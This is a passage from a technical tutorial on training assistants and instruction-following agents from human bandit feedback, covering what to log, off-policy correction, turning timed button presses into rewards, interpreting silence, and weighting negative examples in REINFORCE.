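These proofs assume that one fixed set of weights θ generates every rating, and that every action gets a rating. CerealBar leaders rated only about 63% of actions, and raters' standards change as the agent improves. A group of raters also has no single θ. The model can fit their average, but that average shifts if satisfied customers stop rating. Ratings may also influence each other, as when a leader annoyed by one mistake judges the next few steps harshly.

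Bae and Lee also assume that contexts don't depend on the system's earlier actions, which isn't true of CerealBar. The logistic model may be too simple, because it adds up features with fixed weights. In *Neural Dueling Bandits*, Verma, Dai and colleagues (2024) replaced the sum with a neural network and extended their guarantees for UCB and Thompson sampling to binary feedback. Their guarantees require a very wide network, and their experiments used synthetic data.

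Delayed feedback causes another problem. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes how "clickbait" articles can temporarily mislead a news site's learner, because clicks on them arrive faster than clicks on other articles. The paper's system waits the same length of time after every decision before passing the result to the learner.

With human raters, the bounds are a good reason to prefer one algorithm over another, but they don't accurately predict how many ratings a project will need.

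### What to log

Agarwal and colleagues built a general service at Microsoft for contextual bandit learning. It stores the context, the action, the reward and the action's *propensity*, which is the probability with which the deployed policy chose it. A design that learns from people over several rounds also needs the policy version and the time:

| Item | What to record | What goes wrong without it |
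| --- | --- | --- |
| Context | Everything the policy used, as it was at the moment of the decision | Training pairs the action with information that the policy never had |
| Action | What the person saw, and the policy's own choice if something overrode it | The policy gets credit or blame for somebody else's decision |
| Propensity | The probability of the action after any filters or safety limits | Nobody can correct for how often the policy tried each action |
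| Policy version | The saved parameters, or a reference to them | Nobody can tell which policy a rating concerns or recompute its probabilities |
| Time | When the action appeared and when each press came | Nobody can match presses to actions |
| Rating | Positive, negative or none, and whether the person saw the action and had time to respond | Silence looks like disapproval |

Agarwal and colleagues had seen several of these mistakes in practice. Editors at the news site MSN sometimes lock an article in place, overriding the learner's choice, and typical systems record only the override. Separate programs update readers' browsing histories, so the history in the log may differ from the one the policy used.

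The propensity lets a designer estimate how a different policy would have performed. Suppose the assistant samples replies A, B and C with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. Of 1,000 customers, 300 receive B, and 225 of those press the button. Dividing 225 by 0.3 gives 750, the expected number of presses if all 1,000 had received B. Training can use the same correction. The smallest propensity limits the precision of these estimates. If the assistant halves the share of customers who receive its rarest reply, the designer needs about twice as much data to guarantee the same precision.

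### If the deployed system is deterministic

A deterministic system always gives its most likely output, so every propensity in the log is 1 and every alternative had a probability of 0. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, proved that the usual correction can then lead to a bad policy even with unlimited data, because the correction gives untried actions an estimated reward of zero. That is the lowest possible reward if a thumbs-up counts as 1 and silence as 0, but the highest if approval counts as 0 and disapproval as −1.

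Sachdeva and colleagues tested three remedies: forbid untried actions, estimate their rewards from similar actions, or consider only policies that rarely take untried actions. They found the last particularly effective and convenient. Tran-The, Gupta and colleagues instead return to live users, but explore only the actions missing from the log (*Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support*, 2021).

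Lawrence and Riezler (2018), in *Improving a Neural Semantic Parser by Counterfactual Learning from Human Bandit Feedback*, show how much a system can learn from a deterministic log. Their semantic parser translates English questions into queries for OpenStreetMap, a public map database. They first trained it on 2,000 questions paired with correct queries, then had it produce only its most likely query for each of 1,000 new questions.

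Few people can write database queries, and a rater can't easily check an answer such as the number of hotels in Paris, which was 951. Lawrence and Riezler therefore turned each query into short statements about details such as the town it searched and the kind of place it looked for. Nine people marked the statements right or wrong, with one rater per query, and took 16.4 seconds per query on average. They marked every statement correct for 531 of the 995 valid queries.

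Since every propensity was 1, the parser's designers couldn't correct for its choices. Simply maximising the reward-weighted probability of the logged queries has a flaw, because a parser can raise its score by making all of them more likely, good and bad alike. Lawrence and Riezler's remedy was to divide by the total probability of the logged queries:

$$\hat{R}(\pi) = \frac{\sum_t r_t\, \pi(a_t \mid x_t)}{\sum_t \pi(a_t \mid x_t)}$$

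Making every logged query more likely now raises both sums, so the parser has to favour the approved ones. To save time, they updated the lower sum only four times per pass through the data. They also tried giving a separate reward to each part of a query, so that the parser could learn from partly correct ones. The table gives F1 scores, which combine how many questions the parser answered correctly with how many of its answers were correct:

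| Training method | After human feedback | After simulated feedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (original parser) | 57.45 | 57.45 |
| Imitate only the fully correct queries | 57.79 | 63.22 |
| Reward whole queries | 58.04 | 61.80 |
| Reward each part, with the division above | 58.44 | 64.41 |

Learning from human feedback on 1,000 questions gained about one point, which was statistically significant but small for that many rated questions. Learning from a simulated log of 22,765 questions gained almost seven points. The simulated feedback also had no human error, because Lawrence and Riezler generated it from the correct queries.

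The parser can't learn the right answer from a "wrong" mark alone. It probably learned the right answers from other questions, since the same map labels appear in many queries. About 90% of the errors it corrected after human feedback were wrong labels. For example, it learned to look for florists under "shop: florist" instead of "landuse: retail". A deterministic system can learn this way if its contexts overlap, but it can't learn a label it never uses. Lawrence and Riezler didn't test a parser that sampled its queries, so their results don't show how much more it would have learned by exploring.

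### Asking only when the policy is uncertain

If people's time is scarce, the system can choose when to ask for their judgement. Seraj, Meng and Sylvain (2025), in *Contextual bandits with entropy-based human feedback*, did this using the policy's *entropy*, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability over the actions:

$$H(\pi) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid x) \log \pi(a \mid x)$$

An assistant that gives its three replies probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% has an entropy of 1.03, close to the maximum of 1.10. At 90%, 5% and 5%, the entropy is 0.39. With a threshold of 0.7, the assistant would ask for help only in the first case.

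Seraj and colleagues tested the idea on three datasets in which the learner had to pick a correct label for each item. It always saw whether its choice was right. When its entropy exceeded the threshold, a simulated expert either recommended an action, which the learner then took, or penalised it for choosing a different one. The learners asked for help on fewer than 30% of training steps and did better than versions without an expert. But the experimenters had picked the best threshold for each dataset, which a designer can't do before collecting data.

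More accurate experts did not always help. On one dataset, a learner that followed recommendations had an average cumulative regret of 175 with an expert who was right 60% of the time, but only 111 with one who was right 20% of the time. Seraj and colleagues suggest that good advice stopped the learner from exploring, while bad advice made it try more actions.

Requesting ratings only when entropy is high also misses confident mistakes. An assistant that gives reply A 99% of the time after a few lucky positive ratings has low entropy, so it won't ask for ratings of A. If two replies are equally good, entropy may stay high and the assistant will keep asking even though the choice doesn't matter. A designer can reduce the first problem by also requesting ratings for a small random share of confident decisions. The log should then record whether uncertainty or random selection triggered each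 request, because ratings from uncertain cases don't represent the assistant's ordinary performance.

### What exploration costs users

Slivkins and colleagues note that exploration may be unfair to the users who get worse results because of it, since the benefits go mainly to later users. On the help page, the average loss is small. If B is already the favourite, epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.1 loses about 27 thumbs-up per thousand customers.

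Random exploration does more harm in a task with many steps. If CerealBar's follower used the same rule with its five actions, it would depart from its highest-probability action on 8% of steps. Over ten steps, the chance of at least one departure is 57%. Some departures would do little harm, but a random "stop" would end the instruction early. Sampling from a confident policy usually does less harm because it rarely selects actions to which the policy assigns low probability, although a weak initial policy will still make many mistakes.

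An average also hides rare but serious harm. If one reply tells customers to turn off two-step login, even a 1% chance of sending it puts about ten in every thousand customers at risk. A designer should remove such actions before the system chooses at random, and calculate the propensities from the remaining actions. For less serious risks, the designer can limit exploration to a small share of users and to actions that someone can undo. CerealBar's reboot button helps only after a bad execution has begun.

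## Turning a stream of ratings into a reward for each action

The CerealBar log has one list of the follower's actions, with the time the leader saw each one begin, and another of the leader's button presses, with the time of each. Training needs a single list in which every action has one number. *Reward conversion* is the procedure that matches each press to an action and sets that action's number.

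### The timing rule

Suhr and Artzi count each positive press as +1 and each negative press as −1. They subtract 0.2 seconds from the time of every press, to allow for the leader's reaction, and add up the presses that then fall between the start of one action and the start of the next. The reward is the sign of that total:

$$r_i = \operatorname{sgn} \sum \big\{\, f_j \;\big|\; w^a_i < w^f_j - d \le w^a_{i+1} \,\big\}$$

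Here f_j is the value of press j, w^f_j is its time, w^a_i is the time action i begins, and d is the 0.2-second delay. A positive total gives a reward of +1 and a negative total gives −1. An action with no presses, or with equal numbers of positive and negative presses, gets no reward and produces no training example.

For example, suppose the follower's actions begin at 0.0, 0.8, 1.6 and 2.4 seconds. The leader presses "good" at 0.9 seconds and "bad" at 2.0. After the subtraction, the presses fall at 0.7 and 1.8 seconds. Action 1 therefore gets +1, although the leader pressed "good" after action 2 had begun. Action 3 gets −1, and actions 2 and 4 get nothing.

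Taking the sign discards the number of presses, so five quick presses of "good" count the same as one. This avoids the failure of the TAMER robot that drove off after receiving less praise than usual. *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015) gives another reason to ignore the number: extra presses may express frustration or a judgment of the agent's overall performance.

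The sign rule handles corrections badly. If a leader presses "good" by mistake and then "bad", the two cancel and the rule drops the action. Loftin and colleagues used only the last press for each action, so a correction replaces the mistake. But their agent acted once every two seconds. In a faster task, the second press may be about the next action.

### How long people take to react

People typically press a button 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event they are judging, according to MacGlashan and colleagues. Suhr and Artzi's delay is at the bottom of that range, but it can still capture slower reactions. In the example, action 3 begins at 1.6 seconds and collects every press from 1.8 to 2.6 seconds, which covers any leader who takes between 0.2 and 1.0 seconds to react to the *start* of the action.

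The rule assigns the rating to the wrong action when the leader is reacting to the result of an earlier one. The leader can't see where action 2 has left the follower until the action finishes at 1.6 seconds. The "bad" at 2.0 seconds could be a reaction to that result, delayed by 0.4 seconds, in which case it belongs to action 2.

One way to deal with this uncertainty is to spread each press over several actions. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, did so in TAMER for tasks with several actions per second. They assumed that each press is about one action but that the learner can't know which. They therefore chose a probability distribution for the reaction time, and gave each recent action a share of the credit equal to the probability that it was the target:

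$$c_i = \int_{t_{i-1}}^{t_i} f(t)\, dt$$

Here f is the distribution, and the action began t_i seconds before the press and ended t_{i−1} seconds before it. In mountain car, where the simulated car acted about every 0.15 seconds, they assumed that every reaction time between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds was equally likely, so they spread the credit for each press over three or four actions. In Tetris, with less than one action per second, they didn't need to spread the credit.

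*Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) used a much wider range, from 0.2 to 4 seconds. Its system learns to predict the rating from every action in that range, and weights each action's prediction error by that action's share.

COACH instead moves each press back by a fixed number of actions. MacGlashan and colleagues used a delay of six actions, also about 0.2 seconds, for their robot. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019) adapted COACH to deep neural networks and tested it in Minecraft, where a delay of one action, or just over a second, worked for their trainers.

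These methods give different results for the two presses in the example:

| Method | "Good" at 0.9 s | "Bad" at 2.0 s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subtract 0.2 seconds (Suhr and Artzi) | Action 1 | Action 3 |
| Go back one action (Deep COACH) | Action 1 | Action 2 |
| Spread over 0.2 to 0.8 seconds (TAMER, as MacGlashan and colleagues ran it) | Action 1 | 67% to action 2, 33% to action 3 |
| Spread over 0.2 to 4 seconds (Deep TAMER) | 18% to action 1 | 21% each to actions 1 and 2, 5% to action 3 |

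In the last row, the remaining weight falls on the time before action 1. The wide spread also gives the later "bad" slightly more weight on action 1 than the "good" that was almost certainly about that action. Such errors can average out over many presses in similar situations, because criticism follows bad actions more often than good ones, but they can't average out when there is only a single press about an instruction that nobody will type again.

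If each action lasts several seconds, subtracting 0.2 seconds from the time of a press will usually credit the same action as spreading the press over the period 0.2 to 0.8 seconds earlier. A delay counted in actions has to suit the task, because with actions this long, going back one action moves every press by several seconds. If actions last a fraction of a second, a designer can measure the delay in a pilot by scripting a few obvious mistakes and timing the presses that follow.

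### Passing a reward back to unrated actions

The timing rule left 36.9% of CerealBar actions without a reward. Suhr and Artzi filled many of these gaps by *propagation*, which gives an unrated action the reward of the next rated action if that action is among the next eight. In the example, action 2 takes the −1 from action 3. Action 4 stays without a reward unless one of the eight actions after it is rated.

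Action 2 may or may not deserve the propagated −1, and the log looks the same either way. Suppose action 2 was a turn in the wrong direction and action 3 was a step forward. The leader may have waited to see where the follower was heading before pressing "bad". Action 2 then deserves the −1 more than action 3 does. But if action 2 was the correct turn and action 3 was a second, unnecessary turn, propagation has created a *false disapproval*, a negative reward for a good action.

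Propagation passes rewards only to earlier actions, on the assumption that people judge what they have already seen. That assumption is usually sensible but not always true. Loftin and colleagues cite an experiment by Thomaz and Breazeal in which people gave rewards in anticipation of good actions. Similarly, a leader who presses "good" to encourage the follower towards a card is rating a step the follower has not yet taken.

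Suhr and Artzi looked through their data for common errors in the feedback and added three exceptions:

- A negative reward for "stop" does not pass back. The follower may have stopped one card too early after a series of correct steps.
- If an action selects or deselects a card and gets a negative reward, the examples from all the actions after it are removed. By then the follower has already gone wrong, so it is hard to tell what a rating of its next steps means.
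- If an action gets a positive reward but leaves the pair with selected cards that don't form a valid set, its example is removed and its reward does not pass back. The leader has probably praised a mistake.

The last two depend on the rules of CerealBar, so a designer working on another task would have to find that task's common errors in the same way.

Propagation, with these exceptions, raised the share of actions with a reward from 63.1% to 82.2%, which gave about 30% more training examples from the same games. The error rate stayed at about 7.0%. Suhr and Artzi measured it by manually annotating the actions and feedback from 100 randomly sampled instructions. The extra examples improved the follower only slightly.

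The 7% error rate comes from a small sample, and errors tend to come in runs because one misplaced press can pass back to eight actions, so the true rate could be a few points higher or lower. The overall rate is also a poor measure of errors in negative rewards, which are rare. In the last round of the main experiment, leaders praised 60.3% of actions and criticised 4.7%, so only about 7% of rated actions had a negative rating. If all of those were wrong and every positive rating were right, the overall error rate would still be about 7%. A designer should therefore measure the error rate separately for positive and negative rewards.

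COACH handles the same problem with an *eligibility trace*, a running total of past gradients that shrinks by a factor λ at every step:

$$e \leftarrow \lambda e + \nabla_\theta \log \pi(a \mid x)$$

A press then updates the policy in the direction of e, so an action k steps before the latest one in the trace gets λ^k as much credit. MacGlashan and colleagues used λ = 0.95 for ordinary presses, which gives an action eight steps back about 66% as much credit as the latest one. A stronger "good" button with λ = 0.9999 let the trainer reward a long sequence almost equally. Suhr and Artzi's propagation has no decay, so an action eight steps before a "bad" gets the full −1, but one nine steps before gets nothing.

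An eligibility trace in COACH also changes the credit for actions that already have a rating, which propagation does not do. Arumugam and colleagues' version of COACH is closer to propagation in this respect. It stores short sequences that end in a rated action and contain no other ratings, and spreads the final rating back over each sequence.

Propagation lets a later rating affect earlier actions, but the contextual bandit still ignores long-term rewards. Suhr and Artzi count propagation as part of the conversion from feedback to reward, and their training objective still has a discount factor of zero. Because the learner never adds rewards together, propagation doesn't bring back positive circuits.

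### What silence means

Propagation also interprets missing ratings, by assuming that the user's judgment of an unrated action comes in a later rating. Since most CerealBar ratings are positive, it treats most unrated actions as approved.

Knox and Stone made a more cautious choice in TAMER, where an unrated action changes nothing. A trainer who gives no rating may not be paying attention, or may have stopped training because the agent is already good enough. But ignoring unrated actions also introduces a bias if some people are more likely to press a button than others.

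Suppose the help page adds a thumbs-down button, and 1,000 customers each receive reply A and reply B. Reply B satisfies 750 of them. Of these, 20% press thumbs-up, while 60% of the dissatisfied customers press thumbs-down, which makes 150 presses of each kind. Reply A satisfies only 500 customers. But it is a link that takes people away from the page, so only 10% of either group press anything, which makes 50 presses of each kind. With thumbs-up worth +1 and thumbs-down worth −1, the average rewards are:

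| How the designer treats silence | Reply A | Reply B | Apparent winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| If every customer had rated | 0.00 | +0.50 | B |
| Missing | 0.00 | 0.00 | Neither |
| Neutral (0) | 0.00 | 0.00 | Neither |
| Mild approval (+0.2) | +0.18 | +0.14 | A |
| Mild disapproval (−0.2) | −0.18 | −0.14 | B |

Treating silence as approval favours the reply with fewer button presses, while treating it as disapproval favours the reply with more. Treating it as disapproval picks the right reply here only because more customers happen to leave without rating the worse reply. If customers pressed the buttons equally often after both replies, the bias would matter much less, because it would affect both scores similarly.

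Treating silence as "missing" or "neutral" looks the same in this table, and it is the same in a basic policy gradient, where a reward of zero produces no update. The two differ for a learner that averages the rewards for each action. Suppose a trainer praises a correct action ten times and then, satisfied, says nothing for the next thirty. If silence counts as missing, the average stays at 1. If it counts as neutral, the average falls to 0.25, and the learner may switch to a worse action. This is a real risk because trainers tend to give less feedback as an agent improves.

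The best reading of silence depends on the person. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, asked volunteers to train a virtual dog to chase rats away from a field. Rats came from 12 positions, and the dog could run in four directions. Its choice had no effect on where the next rat appeared, so this was a true contextual bandit. They grouped the training sessions by when people gave feedback:

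| Training habit | Sessions | What silence suggests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Usually rates both right and wrong actions | 93 | Little |
| Usually rates right actions only | 125 | The action was wrong |
| Usually rates wrong actions only | 6 | The action was right |
| Rarely rates anything | 3 | Little |

So in more than half of the sessions, silence was closer to disapproval than to approval. Many of these volunteers came from dog-training groups, where trainers often give treats for good behaviour and withhold them for bad behaviour.

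Loftin and colleagues turned these habits into a probability model. Let μ⁺ be the chance that a trainer stays silent after an action they think is right, μ⁻ the chance that they stay silent after one they think is wrong, and ε the chance that they misjudge the action. Then

$$P(\text{silence} \mid \text{right}) = (1-\varepsilon)\mu^{+} + \varepsilon\mu^{-}, \qquad P(\text{silence} \mid \text{wrong}) = \varepsilon\mu^{+} + (1-\varepsilon)\mu^{-}$$

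Suppose a trainer mostly gives praise, with μ⁺ = 0.1, μ⁻ = 0.9 and ε = 0.2. Silence then follows a right action 26% of the time and a wrong one 74% of the time. A learner that thought an action was 50% likely to be right should lower that estimate to 26% after one silence. If the trainer mostly criticises, with μ⁺ and μ⁻ swapped, the learner should raise the estimate to 74%. Assuming the wrong habit is worse than ignoring silence, because the learner updates in the wrong direction. If μ⁺ and μ⁻ are equal, silence carries no information about whether the action was right.

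Their first algorithm, SABL, needs the designer to choose μ⁺ and μ⁻ in advance. Their second, I-SABL, estimates the trainer's habit during training. Once explicit ratings have shown which action is right in some situations, it can check how often the trainer stayed silent after right and wrong actions. For each situation, it then picks the action with the highest value of

$$\alpha\,(n^{+} - n^{-}) + \beta\, n^{0}$$

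where n⁺, n⁻ and n⁰ are the numbers of positive ratings, negative ratings and silences the action has received there. The weight α is positive. The weight β is positive for a trainer who tends to stay silent after right actions and negative for one who tends to stay silent after wrong ones.

In a study with 43 users, most of them dog trainers, I-SABL learned the whole task correctly in 50% of sessions, against 23% for SABL. This is good evidence that modelling silence helps, because SABL had equal values of μ and so ignored silence. An earlier study found a larger gap between SABL (53%) and two learners that averaged numerical rewards, one ignoring silence (17%) and the other counting it as zero (19%). That gap is little evidence about the value of modelling silence, since SABL ignored it too. SABL's advantage came from other differences, such as treating each rating as evidence about which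 action was right.

A feedback habit found in one group may not hold in another. Loftin and colleagues repeated the dog task with Mechanical Turk workers, who were paid a bonus if the dog learned well. Of 178 sessions, 151 were of the balanced kind and only 25 relied mainly on praise. CerealBar leaders also came from Mechanical Turk and had a similar incentive, so ignoring their silence was probably a reasonable starting point, but visitors to a help page have no such incentive.

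A designer can also tell raters what silence will mean. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) describes experiments in which trainers knew in advance whether the agent would take their silence as positive or negative. The agent performed well only if it interpreted silence the way the trainers expected. Telling raters what silence means is simpler than estimating each person's habit, but it only works if they remember the instruction and are still watching.

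### Reading ratings from people's replies

Many users never press a rating button, but their next message often shows whether the last answer was any good. A customer who writes "no, I meant my work account" implies that the reply was wrong. In *Retrospective Learning from Interactions*, Chen, Gul and colleagues (2024) trained a model on such messages without asking users for ratings.

The study used a game in which a person describes abstract shapes and a model picks them out. Both see the same ten pictures, but only the person knows which three to five are the targets. The person might type "select the butterfly", see the model pick the wrong shape, and type "no, try again". Each message follows one turn by the model, and all the selections in a turn count as a single action, so the conversion to reward doesn't need to account for a reaction delay.

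The model, IDEFICS2-8B, also served as the *decoder* that turned messages into ratings. After each round, Chen and colleagues gave the original version of the model the text of past conversations and asked for a one-word verdict on the person's last message. The binary decoder answers "positive" or "negative", and the three-way decoder can also answer "neutral". In the prompt, they explained that negative feedback often contains corrections and words such as "no" or "undo", while positive feedback often contains words such as "good" or "yes", or moves on to the next stage. They also told the model to lean towards negative if a message sounds neutral, which is most useful for the binary decoder because it has no neutral option.

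This works because recognising a complaint is much easier than doing the task. At first the model won only 31% of games, but it could already classify "not again" as negative. People also found the ratings easier to judge than the actions. Three annotators who checked a subset of turns agreed 93% of the time on whether the speaker was satisfied, but only 65% of the time on exactly what the model should have selected.

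Human annotators judged over 90% of the turns that the decoder marked positive to be either positive or neutral. The decoder therefore rarely mistakes a complaint for approval, though the figure would be lower if neutral turns counted as errors. The annotators were also judging whether the speaker seemed satisfied, and a speaker who seems satisfied can be wrong or merely polite.

False disapprovals were much more common, at roughly 15% of the binary decoder's verdicts. Typically, the person moved on to the next shape without comment and the decoder missed the implied approval. Annotators found that speakers were satisfied with only a third to a half of the model's turns, so the decoder probably lost about a third of all approvals. These errors did limited damage because Chen and colleagues' most successful system trained only on positive examples. A system that penalised every negative verdict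 would have learned to avoid many good actions.

The three-way decoder marked more satisfied turns as neutral, which produced slightly cleaner data but fewer positive examples. Chen and colleagues concluded that the benefit of more data outweighed the harm from a little extra noise. After three rounds of training on positive examples alone, the model won 78.7% of games with the binary decoder and 74.0% with the three-way one. But the evidence for the binary decoder is weak, because each figure comes from only about 330 games and the three-way version was slightly ahead in both earlier rounds.

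The last two turns of the conversation were enough for the decoder, and longer histories seemed to distract it. Asking it for a numerical score instead of a category worked poorly because its scores were badly calibrated.

The method can't rate the final action of a conversation, because no message follows it. In this game, a win ends the conversation at once, so the conversion discards the action that completed the task. A help page would have the same problem.

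Moving on is also harder to interpret outside the game. A player who describes the next shape has usually accepted the last one, but a customer who changes the subject may have the answer they wanted or may have given up on getting it. Before using a decoder on a new service, a designer should have people label a sample of these cases, and treat a change of subject as missing feedback if the labels show that it can mean either.

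## Training on the rewards

After each action has a reward, training has to make the actions with high rewards more likely. The basic rule is short, but it behaves differently on fresh ratings than on old ones, and most of the design choices come from that difference.

### From expected reward to an update

In a given context, the policy's expected reward is the average of f\*(x, a) over the actions, weighted by how often the policy takes each one. Only the policy depends on the parameters θ, so the gradient is

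$$\nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi(a \mid x)\, f^{*}(x,a) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid x)\, f^{*}(x,a)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi(a \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\big[\, r\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi(a \mid x)\,\big]$$

The first step uses the identity ∇π = π ∇ log π to turn a sum over all actions, most of which nobody rated, into an average over the actions the policy takes. A single rated action therefore gives a noisy estimate of the gradient, r ∇ log π(a | x), that is right on average, and this rule is called REINFORCE.

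Suppose the help-page assistant keeps a score for each reply and converts the scores into probabilities of 50% for A, 30% for B and 20% for C using the *softmax* function, which exponentiates each score and divides each result by their sum. When a customer approves of B, the update raises B's score by 0.7 (1 minus its probability) and lowers A's by 0.5 and C's by 0.2. If customers approve of A 50% of the time, B 75% and C 20%, the average changes over many customers are −0.0075 for A, +0.0705 for B and −0.063 for C. A's score falls slightly because its 50% approval is just below the assistant's average of 51.5%.

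### When the choice of numbers doesn't matter

A designer could score approval as 1 and disapproval as 0, or use +1 and −1. The second scale is the first one doubled, minus 1. Subtracting a constant c from every reward changes the expected gradient by

$$-c \sum_a \pi(a \mid x)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi(a \mid x) = -c\, \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi(a \mid x) = 0$$

because the probabilities always sum to 1. The two scales therefore push in the same average direction, and +1/−1 simply pushes twice as hard.

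The 1/0 and +1/−1 scales differ in noise. If the designer doubles the step size for 1/0 to make the average updates equal, the 1/0 updates on the help page have about twice the variance of the +1/−1 updates, so reaching the same precision takes about twice as many ratings. If customers approved of fewer than roughly a quarter of replies, 1/0 would be the less noisy scale. Many systems subtract a *baseline*, such as the average reward, to reduce the noise.

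This equivalence holds only if the current policy chose the actions and every action has a rating. CerealBar's training data meet neither condition.

### Old logs and missing ratings

Let π_old be the policy that chose the logged actions. If training applies the plain rule to that log, adding a constant c to every reward adds c(π_old − π) to the push on each action's score. Suppose the assistant's probabilities for A, B and C have moved from 50/30/20 to 30/60/10 percent. Adding 1 to every reward then pushes A's score up by 0.2, B's down by 0.3 and C's up by 0.1, directly back towards the old policy.

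Several recent papers on language models reach this result. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, show that lowering the baseline pulls the policy towards the one that produced the data, while raising it pushes the policy away. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) describes the pull as imitation of responses from an older version of the model. Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, find that a small pull is useful because it makes the policy less likely to move to actions with little data in the log.

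Missing ratings break the equivalence in another way, because the constant then applies only to rated actions and rewards the policy for getting ratings at all. In the earlier example, replies A and B each drew equal numbers of thumbs-up and thumbs-down, 50 of each per thousand customers for A and 150 of each for B. With +1/−1, both total zero. With 1/0, B wins by 150 to 50, and with 0/−1, A wins because it drew fewer thumbs-down.

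On an old log, a 1/0 scale also discards half of what the raters said. A reward of 0 produces no update, so only the approved actions remain, each with the gradient ∇ log π(a | x). That is *fine-tuning on approved examples*, or ordinary supervised learning that treats every approved action as the right answer. Its loss is

$$-\sum_{\text{approved}} \log \pi(a \mid x)$$

and it is smallest when the policy matches the mix of approved actions in the log. Of every 1,000 customers, 250 approved of A, 225 of B and 40 of C, so training settles at about 49% A, 44% B and 8% C. A remains the favourite because the old assistant gave it more often. Approval rises only from 51.5% to 58.6%. If the designer deployed this policy and then trained only on the new ratings, B would take the lead with 56%, so fine-tuning can get there over several rounds.

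### Why disapproval can wreck a policy

Using −1 for disapproval brings the discarded ratings back, but it creates a more serious problem. For an approved action, log π can't rise above 0, and the upward push on the action's score fades to nothing as its probability π approaches 100%. For a disapproved action, log π can fall towards minus infinity, and the downward push gets stronger as π approaches 0, rising from 0.5 when the probability is 50% to 0.95 when it is 5%.

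Lowering the probability of a disapproved action does little harm with fresh data, because an action with a probability of one in a thousand appears in only one example in a thousand. In a fixed log, the action stays in the data however unlikely it becomes, and training lowers its probability again on every pass. A neural network uses the same parameters for many actions, so these repeated updates eventually damage good actions.

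Le Roux and colleagues saw this when they trained the language model Llama 3 8B on school mathematics problems, with a reward of +1 for a correct solution and −1 for a wrong one. The model generated all the solutions before training began. The plain rule worked well at first, but performance then collapsed, and by the end most of the model's output didn't contain an answer in the required form.

### Weighting the negative examples

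Kojima and colleagues had already faced the problem in CerealBar. In their version the system leads, planning a path for a human follower and writing an instruction that describes it. The whole instruction counts as one action. Afterwards the follower answers yes or no to two questions: whether they carried out the instruction correctly, and whether it was grammatical. If either answer is no, the instruction becomes a negative example for the planned path. If both are yes, it becomes a positive example for the path the person actually walked, and also for the planned path if the two match. An instruction that sent someone to the wrong card can therefore still teach the system how to describe the route to that card.

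Each round retrained the model for 400 passes over the data, so every bad instruction would have pushed the parameters 400 times. Kojima and colleagues found that training on negative examples with the plain rule made the system "largely unusable", and they didn't deploy that version. Their remedy was to multiply each negative example by the action's new probability divided by its propensity:

$$\frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid x)} \cdot (-1) \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi(a \mid x) = -\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\, \pi(a \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid x)}$$

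Training now lowers the action's probability rather than its logarithm, and a probability can't go below zero. If an action had probability 0.5 when it was logged and has probability 0.05 under the current policy, its weight is 0.1, which reduces the size of the gradient on its score from 0.95 to 0.095.

They left positive examples at a weight of 1. The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its words, so the ratio can become very large. If training raises each of 12 words from 50% to 80%, the sentence's weight becomes about 280, and that one example would outweigh hundreds of others.

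Over 14 rounds and 1,445 games, the share of instructions that people completed as planned rose from 44.7% to 79.3%. When the untrained first model played again in the last round, it scored 45.1%, so the players' growing experience doesn't explain the gain. However, the system's vocabulary shrank. In samples of 100 failed instructions, the number that left out necessary detail rose from 8 to 26. There were far fewer failures by then, so such instructions went from about 5% to 7% of all instructions, which is a small change for samples of that size.

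### Clipping the weight

Suhr and Artzi weighted the positive examples too, and adopted a suggestion from a footnote in the earlier paper to put a ceiling on the weight:

$$\Delta = \min\!\left(1,\; \frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid x)}\right) r\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi(a \mid x)$$

π_old is the policy from the round in which the follower took the action. If π_old gave an action a probability of 0.5 and the current policy gives it 0.9, its weight would be 1.8, but the ceiling reduces it to 1. Human demonstrations keep a weight of 1.

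Without the ceiling, the weighting would correct exactly for the old policy's choices, so that each action would count, on average, as often as the new policy takes it. With the ceiling, each action counts at the lower of its rates under the two policies. Clipping therefore biases training by undercounting every action that has become more common. In the move from 50/30/20 to 30/60/10, B counts as if it were still at 30%. With +1/−1 rewards, the average push on B's score is 0.096 instead of the correct 0.156, so in this case the direction is right but progress is slower.

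Clipping the weights prevents any single example from dominating. Le Roux and colleagues found that unclipped weights worked as well as their own method under default settings, although the updates kept growing during training. In a harder test, with 60% wrong answers and a looser limit on the size of each update, the model with unclipped weights gave invalid answers 31% of the time, up from 12% before training.

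Weighting positive examples also weakens the update for approved actions that have become unlikely. An action whose probability has dropped from 0.5 to 0.05 gets a weight of only 0.1, just when its probability should be raised most. Le Roux and colleagues therefore give positive examples a full weight of 1 and apply the clipped weight only to negative ones. Their rule recovered better when correct answers were rare, while clipping the weights of both kinds reached a slightly higher peak. Positive ratings are plentiful in CerealBar, so this problem is probably small there.

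### How much should blame count?

Chen and colleagues set the reward in their picture-selection game to 1 for positive feedback, 0 for neutral and −0.1 for negative. Like Kojima and colleagues, they weighted only the negative examples.

When approval is worth +1 and disapproval −1, an action gains from its ratings only if people approve of it more than half the time. If disapproval is worth −0.1 instead, ten disapprovals cancel one approval and the threshold falls to 9%. Adding a neutral category makes the scales differ on fresh data too. A neutral response is halfway between approval and disapproval on a +1/0/−1 scale, but almost as bad as disapproval on Chen and colleagues' scale.

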